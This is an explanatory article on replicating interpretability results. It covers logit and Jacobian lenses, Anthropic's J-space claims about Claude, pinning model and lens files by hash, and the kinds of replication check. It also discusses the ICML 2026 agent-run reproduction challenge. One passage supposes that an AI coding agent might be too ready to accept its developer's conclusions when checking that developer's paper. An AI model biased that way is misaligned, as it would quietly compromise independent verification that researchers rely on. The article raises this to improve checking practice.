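# Replication in interpretability research: what public model weights and pinned lens files do and do not establish

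## Language models, lenses and the files that researchers publish

Interpretability research studies what a trained model computes on the way from a question to an answer, and which intermediate results the answer depends on. Its claims are hard to check from a paper alone. For example, a paper might claim that a model represents the word "spider" before it answers that the animal that spins webs has eight legs. That claim depends on the particular model, the method used to turn its internal numbers into words, and the choice of prompts. So interpretability researchers increasingly publish the files behind their results, and other people download and run them, or try to get the same result without them.

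Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in a paper about Claude. Claude is a closed model, meaning that only Anthropic holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Within days, people had applied the method to a range of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The public therefore has plenty of files for the method, but not the weights of the models that the paper measured. How much the public files can settle about the paper's claims depends on what they contain, and explaining their contents requires a short account of how a language model works.

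### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small network that works on each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

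Between layers, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because every later layer can use what an earlier layer adds. The vector encodes little more than the identity of the token at its position at the first layer, and by the last it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

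The last step turns the final vector into a prediction. The model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size, then multiplies it by a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The vector at an intermediate layer l is an activation, written h_l. It may have thousands of entries, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them. A lens is a method for turning an activation into something readable, usually a ranked list of tokens. The definition is loose, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) applies the term to more or less anything that takes activations and gives a "somewhat human-interpretable" output.

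### The logit lens

The oldest of these methods is also the simplest. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers, residual-stream vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and applied the model's last step too early. Instead of waiting for the final vector, the logit lens feeds an intermediate one straight into the unembedding:

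logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The lens often gave sensible guesses, though there was no guarantee that it would give anything but noise. When GPT-2 processed the opening of the GPT-3 paper and reached "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at intermediate layers. At "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" before the model's prediction changed to "oregressive", the correct ending. The guesses tended to move smoothly towards the model's final output, though in the earliest layers they were sometimes nonsense.

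The same post explains how the logit lens could fail. A model could perform exactly GPT-2's computation but rotate its vectors by an arbitrary angle at every layer. It would keep all the information and produce the same output, but applying W_U halfway up would produce gibberish because W_U fits only the last layer's coordinates. This is less likely in real transformers because each layer adds to the stream, which leaves the coordinates unchanged by default, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But neither rules out a gradual drift in the coordinates, and later researchers found the logit lens unreliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls it "often brittle" and proposes the tuned lens, which uses a small translator trained for each layer to map the activation to the model's final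 prediction.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a different correction. They start from how a very small change to the activation at layer l affects the residual stream at the final layer. For small enough changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. A change at token position t can affect the final vector at that position and at every later position t′.

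A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes two things together: the general tendency of some direction in the activation to make the model produce a certain word, and whatever that direction happens to be doing in this one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency, so they average:

J_l = the average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

The corpus for the average was a thousand sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles a model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, and a lens file stores these matrices. For a model with GPT-2's 1,600-number vectors, each matrix would hold about 2.6 million numbers.

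To use the lens, one multiplies the activation by the matrix for its layer and then proceeds as before:

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, this is the logit lens again.

Two dimensions are enough to see what the extra matrix does. Leave out normalisation, and suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens, A with the unembedding row (1, 0) and B with the row (0, 1). Let the activation be h = (1, 0). The logit lens scores A at 1 and B at 0, so it reads A. Now let the Jacobian matrix be

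J = [[0.2, 0], [0.9, 0.1]]

Then J h = (0.2 × 1 + 0 × 0, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = (0.2, 0.9). A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9, so the J-lens gives B. In this small model, the first number of the activation mostly feeds into the second number of the final vector, which the logit lens does not take into account.

With the two rows of J swapped, the same activation gives (0.9, 0.2), so the readout returns to A. Only the lens file has changed. A J-lens readout therefore depends on the lens file as well as the model, and anyone who reports one has to say which file they used.

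Two lens files for one real model would seldom disagree that much, since both estimate the same kind of average, but the person who fits a lens still makes choices. For instance, the formula above runs to the final layer, whereas the default lens that Gurnee and colleagues used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer short, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They tried several variants and found the results fairly consistent. More data helped only modestly, and with as few as ten prompts the J-lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on their tests. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a larger change in *Circuits Updates*. Their "J++ lens" groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one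 matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens with no other change. On their tests, it gave different words for the same activations and surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a small, open-weight, 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give fillers such as "been" and "not"; "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" replace it. "Spiders" is a poor guess at the next word of the prompt, but it is an intermediate step toward the answer, which is what the J-lens is meant to show.

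Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step in advance. The J-lens recovered the step more often than the logit lens on all six, by a modest margin on two and a large one on four. The tuned lens came last. It tended to show the model's eventual output instead, which is what it is trained to predict. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

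The lens has limits that matter for replication. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, if at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, some make no sense to people, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know why. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the method finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them.

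### Changing an activation on purpose

A word in a readout might still represent something that has no effect on the model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test this, researchers change the activation (an intervention) and check whether the output changes as predicted.

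The J-lens supplies the directions along which to make the change. Each row of the matrix product W_U J_l is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Three interventions use this row, called the token's lens vector, v.

- **Steering** adds some amount of a lens vector to the activation: h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that they might have injected a thought, added the vector for "lightning" while the model processed the question, and asked what it detected. It answered lightning. Across a hundred concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.
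- **Swapping** exchanges two concepts. Given the lens vectors for a source token and a target token, one works out how much of each best accounts for the activation (these two amounts are its lens coordinates), trades the amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. In symbols, with V holding the two vectors as columns, V† its pseudoinverse and c = V†h the coordinates, the new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ switches the two entries of c.
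- **Ablation** removes a concept by setting the activation's component along its lens vector to zero. Researchers can ablate one word or many. In the broadest version in the paper, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers, sparing any word that the model was about to output anyway.

For example, let the source vector be (1, 0, 0), the target vector (0, 1, 0) and the activation (3, 0.5, 2). Steering towards the target with α = 2 gives (3, 2.5, 2), swapping gives (0.5, 3, 2), and ablating the source gives (0, 0.5, 2). The third number stays at 2 because both vectors are zero in that position. Real lens vectors are not at right angles like these, so the swap needs the pseudoinverse.

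The best-known swap uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Exchanging the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" changes the answer to 6. This is far stronger evidence than the readout alone, because the answer would have stayed at 8 if the coordinates only reflected the model's computation without affecting it. The result still depends on the lens file, because the vectors for "spider" and "ant" come from the same matrices as the readout, and a different file would push the activation in a somewhat different direction.

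### What Anthropic claimed and what it released

Based on experiments like these, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that Claude models have a small, privileged set of internal representations, which they named the J-space. They claimed it plays much the same role as the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared channel whose contents become available to many separate processes in the brain at once. Formally, the J-space consists of the activations that can be formed by combining a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25. According to the paper, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, yet the model can report what is in it, bring concepts into it on instruction, reason with them silently and reuse them across different tasks, while routine work such as fluent continuation of a text mostly bypasses it. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.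 The researchers confirmed key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. The effects were substantial but far from uniform. On fifty two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate for a random alternative produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers tested whether one swap would carry over to many different questions, it worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

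Anthropic published a code repository, *jacobian-lens*, along with the paper. Its code fits a J-lens to an open-weight model, applies it and visualises the results. The repository also contains the prompts for the paper's experiments and for its comparison of lenses. The code and prompts are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. Anthropic describes the code as a reference implementation that it does not maintain.

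Finished lenses for other companies' models are also available. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, worked with Anthropic on an interactive demonstration. Soon after the launch, it offered lenses for 36 open models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The lenses in the public repository *jacobian lens* were produced with Anthropic's own library, according to the repository's card. Other people have fitted more lenses, including one contributor who made a lens for a small DeepSeek model overnight on a laptop, using forty prompts, according to the description of *jspace-lenses*.

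Anthropic did not release the weights of any Claude model. Without them, nobody outside the company can compute Claude's activations, which are needed to fit a lens to Claude, check a readout or repeat the swap of "spider" for "ant" on the model Anthropic used. From Claude itself, outsiders have only the paper, with its figures and some interactive pages of readouts. The code repository also omits the text over which Anthropic averaged its Jacobians. This omission matters less, because the paper reports that the choice of text made little difference, but anyone who fits a new lens still has to choose a corpus.

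### Revisions, commits and hashes

A file published online can change while its download link stays the same, for example when a developer fixes a bug, uploads a better lens or replaces a model's weights. Someone who wants to repeat a result therefore needs a way to request the version of the file that was originally used.

Code and model weights are mostly stored in repositories, which are folders with a recorded history. Each time the owner saves a set of changes, the system records a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole folder, and identifies it with a long string of letters and digits. A revision is the name a user specifies to select one state of the folder. It can be a commit identifier, which always refers to the same snapshot, or a label such as "main", which by convention refers to the current version and is updated with every new commit.

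A hash does a similar job for a single file. It is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from the file's contents, and in practice changing even one byte gives a different string. Under SHA-256, a common procedure, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long whether the file contains one word or many gigabytes of weights, so two people can check that they have the same weights by comparing 64 characters. Commit identifiers are also hashes, computed from the contents of the folder and its history, so altering an old snapshot changes its identifier.

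An artifact is any published file that a result depends on, and it is pinned when a report of the result gives its commit identifier or hash. A J-lens readout depends on at least two artifacts, the model and the lens, and they have to match each other. The lens files in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* include the model's revision in their names because the model's developers published snapshots from many points in its training, and each snapshot has its own Jacobian. The usage example in Anthropic's repository loads the model and the lens by name without pinning either. This is normal for a short demonstration, but the same code run a year apart can load different files and print different words.

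## Re-checks, re-runs, replications and outside verification told apart

Suppose a researcher pins a model and a lens file, runs the published code a year later and gets the same words as before. This rules out some ways the original result could be wrong but not others, depending on whether the researcher worked on the original paper, whether any of the code is new, and whether the model is the one the paper is about. People tend to call all such checks "replication", which makes it hard to say what a successful one has shown.

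### Five kinds of check

The checks differ in who runs them, whose materials they use (code, prompts, lens files, stored measurements), and which model they test. In the Hugging Face article, a J-lens on a small Gemma 3 model gave "spiders". If the article's author reloads the stored files and compares the ranks, that is an author-run re-check. A reader who downloads the same weights, lens file and code and makes the same comparison is doing a third-party re-run.

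In an independent replication, the reader keeps the Gemma model but writes new code, fits a new lens and collects new measurements, preferably on prompts that the article did not use. Looking for the effect in a Llama model instead is a replication on another model, whether or not the code is new.

External verification is for claims that outsiders cannot test on their own. An outside party gets access to the original model and records, and confirms or rejects a stated claim about them. For example, an auditor with Anthropic's permission to load Claude Sonnet 4.5 could test whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

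| Check | Who runs it | With whose materials | On which model | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author-run re-check | The original authors | Their own stored artifacts | The original | Damaged or altered files; copying mistakes between the logs and the paper; results that change from run to run |
| Third-party re-run | Outsiders | The authors' artifacts | The original | Missing files; undocumented steps; published numbers that the artifacts do not produce |
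| Independent replication | Outsiders | Their own code and new measurements | The original | Bugs in the authors' code; results that depend on the authors' prompts or settings |
| Replication on another model | Outsiders | The authors' or their own | One that the original study did not use | Claims that are too broad, such as one about language models in general that holds only in Gemma |
| External verification | An outside party with access | The owner's records, plus the verifier's own tests | The original, often closed | False or mistaken statements about a model that outsiders cannot load, including a mix-up over which version the authors measured |

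The rows are not ordered from weak to strong. A team could confirm the spider effect with new code and new prompts even if the article's own log was entirely wrong, and only a re-run would reveal the bad log.

Without Anthropic's help, outsiders can do only one of the five for the Claude results, which is to try another model, even if they write all the code themselves. *JLence*, a public repository, reimplements the J-lens from its written description in a few hundred lines of PyTorch and runs it on a Mac with four small Qwen and Gemma models. The repository's notes give the lack of public code as the reason, although Anthropic did release some. One test compares the computed Jacobian with a direct measurement, made by changing an activation slightly and recording how far the final vector moves. The two agreed to within one or two per cent. New code like this can expose a mistake in the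 method that running Anthropic's library would repeat. But none of the four models is Claude, so the work cannot show that Anthropic measured Claude correctly.

Running the same prompt through a language model again adds almost no evidence, because the weights are fixed and the activations come out the same apart from tiny numerical differences. A new measurement therefore requires a new prompt or, where the model samples its answers at random, a new random seed.

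Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, distinguishes re-checking stored results from replicating a model's behaviour. The 2026 experiment counted how often Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, gave a firm answer when a decisive fact was missing and one tool call would have supplied it. This happened in 33 of 512 responses. An offline replay of the stored responses reproduced every score exactly, but Bronder points out that a new behavioural replication would test whether the model fails again on new prompts and new seeds. Replaying the stored files will always give 33 failures, but the rate might differ in a replication, since 29 of the 31 prompt templates that produced the failure did so under only one of the two seeds Bronder tried. Bronder adds that hashes and commit histories show which files the study used and are not evidence about how the model behaves. The paper calls the offline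 replay "independent", but it is an author-run re-check, and the code and data are in a private repository.

### The ACM's terms and the National Academies' terms

Two sets of official definitions cover many of these distinctions. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) separates reproducibility from replicability mainly by whether new data is collected. Reproducibility means getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collected their own data. A finding is generalizable if it also appears in a different context or population.

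The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes computing journals and conference proceedings, defines three terms in *Artifact Review and Badging* according to who did the work and who made the artifacts. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result with the original authors' artifacts. Replicability means that an independent group can get the same result with artifacts it developed entirely on its own.

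| Check | Nearest ACM term | Nearest National Academies term |
|---|---|---|
| Author-run re-check | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
| Third-party re-run | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Independent replication | Replicability | Replicability |
| Replication on another model | No separate term | Generalizability |
| External verification | None | None |

The vocabularies conflict when a check mixes old and new parts. If outsiders run the authors' code on two hundred new prompts, the National Academies would call this a replication because the data are new, while ACM would call it a reproduction because the code is the authors'. FSE, a software engineering conference that uses ACM's badges, gives the "reproduced" badge when outsiders relied even "in part" on the authors' artifacts, and the "replicated" badge only when they used none.

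The National Academies and ACM also disagree about who can replicate a study. The National Academies allow investigators to replicate their own study in the same laboratory, so a company that repeats its experiment on new prompts can say that it replicated the result. ACM requires an independent group, so the company could not make that claim under ACM's definition.

ACM's two terms are harder to interpret in older papers because their meanings used to be reversed. The phrase "reproducible research" dates from the early 1990s, when researchers who processed seismic recordings began to publish their data and code together, and many fields still use "reproducible" in that sense. In 2016 ACM adopted the opposite usage, with "replicated" for work that reused the authors' artifacts. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the words after discussions with a US standards body.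 Badges from before 15 May 2020 follow the old definitions, so "Results Replicated" means that outsiders used the authors' artifacts if the paper is from 2019, but that they did not if it is from 2021. On ACM's archived page for the old version, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the heading for reproducibility specifies a different experimental setup, but the text under it specifies the same one.

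ACM also awards badges for the artifacts themselves, which do not certify that anyone has checked a result. Under the old version's rules, authors could earn "Artifacts Available" by releasing only the data behind the figures. For the badge for documented, working artifacts, they had to include everything relevant "to the extent possible" but could leave out proprietary parts. Authors could therefore earn both badges for a paper about a closed model without releasing the model.

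Before calling a check a success, we also have to decide how close the numbers must be. A re-run should match closely, sometimes byte for byte. For new measurements, which won't match that closely, the National Academies ask whether the two results are consistent given the uncertainty in each. On Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's swaps produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on fifty questions. With one trial per question, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, so another fifty questions could easily give 62% without contradicting the first result.

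### Degrees of independence

Independence is a matter of degree. Two studies can share people, code, prompts, a lens file, a model, incentives or the AI agent that did the work, and anything they share can cause the same mistake in both.

Shared code is the clearest example of how a re-run can repeat an error. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (Besanson, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier experiment in the same series. Claude Haiku had wrapped every answer in a code fence, the punctuation that marks off code in a text, and the parser did not allow for this, so it rejected all 3,000 answers as invalid. Running the same parser on the same answers would have produced the same 3,000 rejections. Someone writing a new parser would probably have looked at a few answers first and seen the code fences.

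A smaller overlap can still matter. Besanson's later paper compares two simulations of the same decision rule, which agree on all 10,000 items. Both evaluate the rule with the same code, so Besanson warns that their agreement does not independently test that code.

Prompts and lens files get less attention than code. A team that writes all its own code but uses Anthropic's published prompts inherits anything lucky or unrepresentative about them. Two teams that download one lens file share its errors, in interventions as well as in readouts. (A shared model is a different matter, since an independent replication requires it. The risk is only that both teams are right about that model and wrong about models in general.)

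The influence of people and incentives is harder to record. A reviewer who has spent weeks talking to the authors may read an ambiguous result the way they do. A company usually wants its own method to work, while a competitor may want it to fail or may want to use it. Most recently, studies have begun to share AI agents. If two teams ask the same coding agent to implement the J-lens, both implementations may contain the same misunderstanding even if the teams never exchange code.

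A calculation shows how much a shared part can cost. Start at even odds that a claim is true, and suppose that if it is false, a bug in the original code is to blame. The percentages here are illustrative, not estimates from data. If the claim is true, a re-run of the same code agrees 95% of the time, because installations sometimes go wrong. If a bug makes the claim false, the re-run still agrees 90% of the time, because it runs the bug again. By Bayes' rule, the belief after agreement is

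0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

so belief rises from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose that someone writes a fresh implementation. It agrees only 80% of the time when the claim is true, since new code has bugs of its own, but it agrees just 10% of the time when the claim is false:

0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.89

If the fresh implementation agrees, belief in the claim rises to about 89%, even though new code agrees less often than a re-run when the claim is true. The size of the update depends on how often a check agrees when the claim is true, divided by how often it agrees when the claim is false. That ratio is about 1.06 for the re-run and 8 for the new code. Ten more re-runs would hardly help, because they would all contain the same bug and would almost certainly agree once the first had. If the fresh implementation failed to reproduce the result, belief would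 fall to about 18%.

These numbers apply to only one kind of error. Suppose instead that the authors may have typed the wrong figures into their paper. A re-run might agree 95% of the time when the figures are right and 5% when they are wrong, so agreement would raise belief in them from 50% to 95%. Fresh code that uses the same prompts does little to detect badly chosen prompts. If it agreed 80% of the time when the finding is right and 60% when it is wrong, agreement would raise belief from 50% to only 57%. One therefore has to say which error a check was supposed to catch before asking whether it was independent.

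### Hard cases

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the J-lens paper and published their responses with it, including one from Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In its preface to the collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says that Nanda's contribution includes "an independent replication of some of our findings on an open-weight model". Nanda reports in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the core claims held on Qwen 3.6 27B, which makes this a replication on a different model from Claude.

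Nanda's review was partly independent. Nanda works for a competitor and would like to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini models, which is a good reason to find out whether it works. Nanda is also not convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space, and offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace. But Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied the paper before publication, and Nanda already suspected that models have some such space and so "didn't require that much evidence to be convinced". This doesn't make the Qwen results wrong, but it makes them somewhat weaker evidence than the same results from a sceptic whom nobody had asked.

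The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory inspired much of the paper, were more closely involved. They had several exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Dehaene and colleagues objected, for instance, that the paper had not shown concepts entering the J-space in an all-or-none way, as their theory predicts for conscious access in the brain. The paper then gained an analysis of how the J-space handles ambiguous evidence. The criticism was useful and probably improved the paper, but it is not an outside check in any of the five senses, because Anthropic ran the new analysis on its own model.

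The word "replication" can also describe something much smaller, such as recomputing results from stored data. Besanson studies a system in which a language model reads a document and passes what it finds to a fixed rule, which allows or denies an action. The evidence is 36,000 stored model replies. One of the paper's review rounds, "a mechanical replication from a fresh clone", used separate analysis code to recompute every table from a newly downloaded copy of the paper's repository. This was a re-check, because it could catch mistakes in the arithmetic but could not show whether the models would give similar replies a second time.

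An outside researcher, Eduardo Arana, also ran the paper's own analysis on macOS with a newer version of Python, and the output matched the published results byte for byte. This was a third-party re-run, and Besanson acknowledges that a reproduction from the stored replies "calls no model". Collecting new replies would have been cheap, since the original 36,000 calls cost $8.26.

A static audit is a smaller check still. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, which makes an agent tool for reproducing papers, ran a challenge to test the major claims of every paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, with AI coding agents. In its guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed them to divide each paper into claims, test each claim and publish a logbook with the scripts, commands and results. The agents had to attempt a reproduction even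 if a paper came without code. Hugging Face welcomed several attempts at the same paper. An automated judge awarded each claim two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a test at toy scale, and no points otherwise.

One entry, *Evidence boundaries*, is a static audit of a paper on the theory of continual learning. It extracts six claims from the paper, lists the five files in the paper's repository at a pinned commit, and notes that there is no licence file. The entry's author ran none of the paper's code, downloaded no data and trained no model, and states that the audit establishes "neither numerical reproduction nor independent confirmation of the theorems". The six claims stay "unverified", and the audit is none of the five kinds of check. The National Academies first ask whether a study is transparent enough for others to check, and a static audit can help answer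 that. It does not address their next question, whether the data and analysis support the result.

The challenge's rules also allowed an agent to replace a paper's closed model with a comparable open one and still earn full marks, as long as the model was not itself the research contribution. That may be fair for a paper about a prompting technique, but in an interpretability paper the model is the object of study, so replacing Claude with Qwen changes the research question.

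Hugging Face let participants use any agent and gave Anthropic's Claude Code as one example. If someone outside Anthropic gives Claude Code the J-lens paper and asks it to test the claims on an open model, an outsider is still running the check. That makes it a replication on another model, as it would be if that person had written the code by hand, although Anthropic both wrote the paper and trained the agent.

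When an outsider uses Claude to reimplement a method from an Anthropic paper, the check may not be fully independent, even if everyone acts in good faith. The agent may have seen the paper or its code in training. If Anthropic's researchers used Claude to write some of the original code, both implementations could contain the same misreading of a formula. Training might also have made the agent too ready to accept its developer's conclusions. These problems are possible rather than established, and the outsider can take simple precautions against them. These include having another company's agent write a second implementation, keeping the full record of both sessions, and adding a test with a known null result to catch an agent that confirms everything.

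### Whether to reward replications

Rebuilding someone else's experiment is slow and has seldom helped a researcher's career much. Skipping it mostly harms other people. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should have a "Refutations and Critiques" track, says that when flawed papers win acceptance or prizes, others learn that they can get away with less rigour, careful work loses attention, and later researchers waste time building on results that do not hold. One of its examples is a privacy paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022 and that other researchers then publicly disputed. The National Academies have said they hope that replications whose value outweighs their cost will come to count in a scholar's career.

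Replications are especially important in AI safety because the people who build on a result may be deciding whether a model is safe to release. Nanda thinks the J-lens and its successors could become a standard tool for auditors, but also expects many false positives. It would be better to find out how many through replications, before an audit fails because of them.

The ICML challenge gives some idea of how much checking modest rewards can prompt. Its prizes totalled $4,500 in computing credits. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%, and 266 papers reproduced in full. Some of the errors were real and substantial, such as a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function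 in the code that differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens. Authors contacted by the organisers confirmed several of the findings and began making corrections.

The same challenge also provides evidence against rewards. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so rewards can also create work for authors who made no mistake. A commenter under a post by ProCreations, who came second, checked the public records and found 405 claims with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. One AI model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook.

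In one of these cases, two participants tested the same corollary. One tested the exact endpoint the corollary covers, α = 2/3, at 60 widths and found that the claim failed. The other tested four smaller values of α at three widths and attributed a miss at α = 0.66 to slow convergence. The commenter wrote that "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper", and the judge accepted both logbooks after grading each on the evidence in it.

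Points also encourage volume. The two leaders produced more than 350 logbooks each, or about 19 a day. A small entry by JIghomena in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* tested a paper about recommending AI agents to users by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems, of which it solved four. JIghomena estimated that the entry would score five points for five toy-scale claims. Every hour that a safety researcher spends on somebody else's experiment is also an hour away from new work, which is a serious loss in a small field if the replication only runs the authors' code again.

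These objections seem to be mostly about how to reward replications. The challenge paid equally for confirmation and falsification, which is a good rule because it removes the incentive to agree with the paper. But paying the same for a re-run as for a fresh implementation is a bad rule, because it will mostly attract re-runs, which take far less work and are worth far less if the worry is a bug. It would be better to pay extra for new code and new measurements, and to ask participants to state beforehand which result would count against the claim.

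The organisers were stricter about the prizes than about the points. They verified the winners' results themselves, and they required a full record of the agent's session for the two special awards, best reproduction with a human in the loop and best falsification. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an older scheme, offers a peer-reviewed publication instead of points, whether or not the reproduction succeeds. It is slower, but a reviewer can ask why somebody tested α at 0.5 and not at the endpoint.

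## What a pinned lens file establishes

Three unrelated repositories on Hugging Face share the name *jspace-lenses*. Solarkyle's contains Jacobian lenses for four versions of Google's Gemma 4 and for Qwen3.6-27B. Festyve's contains the DeepSeek lens that took a night to compute on a laptop. The third contains lenses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with matrices estimated from random projections instead of computed row by row. If a paper cited only "jspace-lenses" as the source of a readout, readers could not tell which file to download.

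A hash removes this ambiguity, but it is easy to overrate because it leaves several closely related questions open.

### What each match shows

Suppose a paper reports that "spider" ranks first at layer 40 of Qwen3.6-27B, and gives the prompt, the code, the model's commit identifier and the SHA-256 hash of the lens file. If a reader's downloaded lens file has the same hash, it is byte-for-byte identical to the one used in the paper. Pinning a commit has the same effect, even for files too big to store in the commit itself. For one 134-megabyte file that Neuronpedia uploaded to Hugging Face, the commit holds a 134-byte text pointer containing the SHA-256 hash of the real file.

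A match is only as reliable as the source of the hash. If a repository's owner publishes the hash next to the file, readers can use it to detect a corrupted download, but the owner, or anyone who steals the owner's password, can replace both at once. Readers could detect that replacement by checking the file against a hash printed in the paper.

The model's commit identifier shows which weights the researchers say they fitted the lens to. They could be wrong without knowing it. For example, they might fit the lens in March and copy the model's current commit into the documentation in July, after the developer has updated the weights.

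Next, the reader runs the code and "spider" ranks first, so the stored files do produce the published number. But the researchers might still have fitted the lens differently from how they describe, picked the one prompt that worked, or misread what "spider" in a readout implies about the model.

A table can be reproducible even if the experiment it describes was never run. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, examined an archived test of AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. The test was supposed to compare two prompts, A and B, but the sixty Claude calls labelled A or B had all used a third prompt, C, because of how the code passed its settings. Kozłowski could correct the arithmetic and reproduce the corrected table, but re-analysis could not provide responses to prompts that had never been sent, and Kozłowski withdrew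 the original claims.

Kozłowski says that checksums (hashes for checking files) verify identity, while deciding whether two prompts make a sensible comparison takes a separate check. But hashing the text of each request as it was sent would have made the mistake obvious here, because A and B would have had the same hash. The equivalent for a lens is to hash the token sequences used in the fit as well as name the corpus.

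Selection of examples is harder to detect from files. The usage example for Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* is a prompt about the currency used in the country shaped like a boot. Solarkyle's sample code uses nearly the same prompt, and so does the sanity check in *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, where words for Italy appear in the middle layers and words for the euro at layer 27. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a lens works at all, but it can't show how often the lens works, because people reuse this prompt knowing that it gives a good answer. If a lens gave a sensible intermediate step on only one prompt in ten, someone who tried twenty prompts would have an 88% chance of finding at least one good example, and every re-run of that example would succeed.

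*Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters*, a collection of lenses for a tool that inspects models token by token, uses the stabilization of the Jacobians' running average as its quality criterion, but warns that this "does not by itself prove that every readout is semantically correct". Interventions are better evidence of semantic correctness.

### Two lenses for Qwen3.6-27B

Solarkyle's lens for Qwen3.6-27B has a counterpart in Camila Blank's *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which has lenses for eight models. Solarkyle and Blank both call their file a J-lens, and both files are named lens.pt. The two repositories document the files as follows.

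| Field | solarkyle | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Model revision | 6a9e13bd6fc8 | Not among the fields listed |
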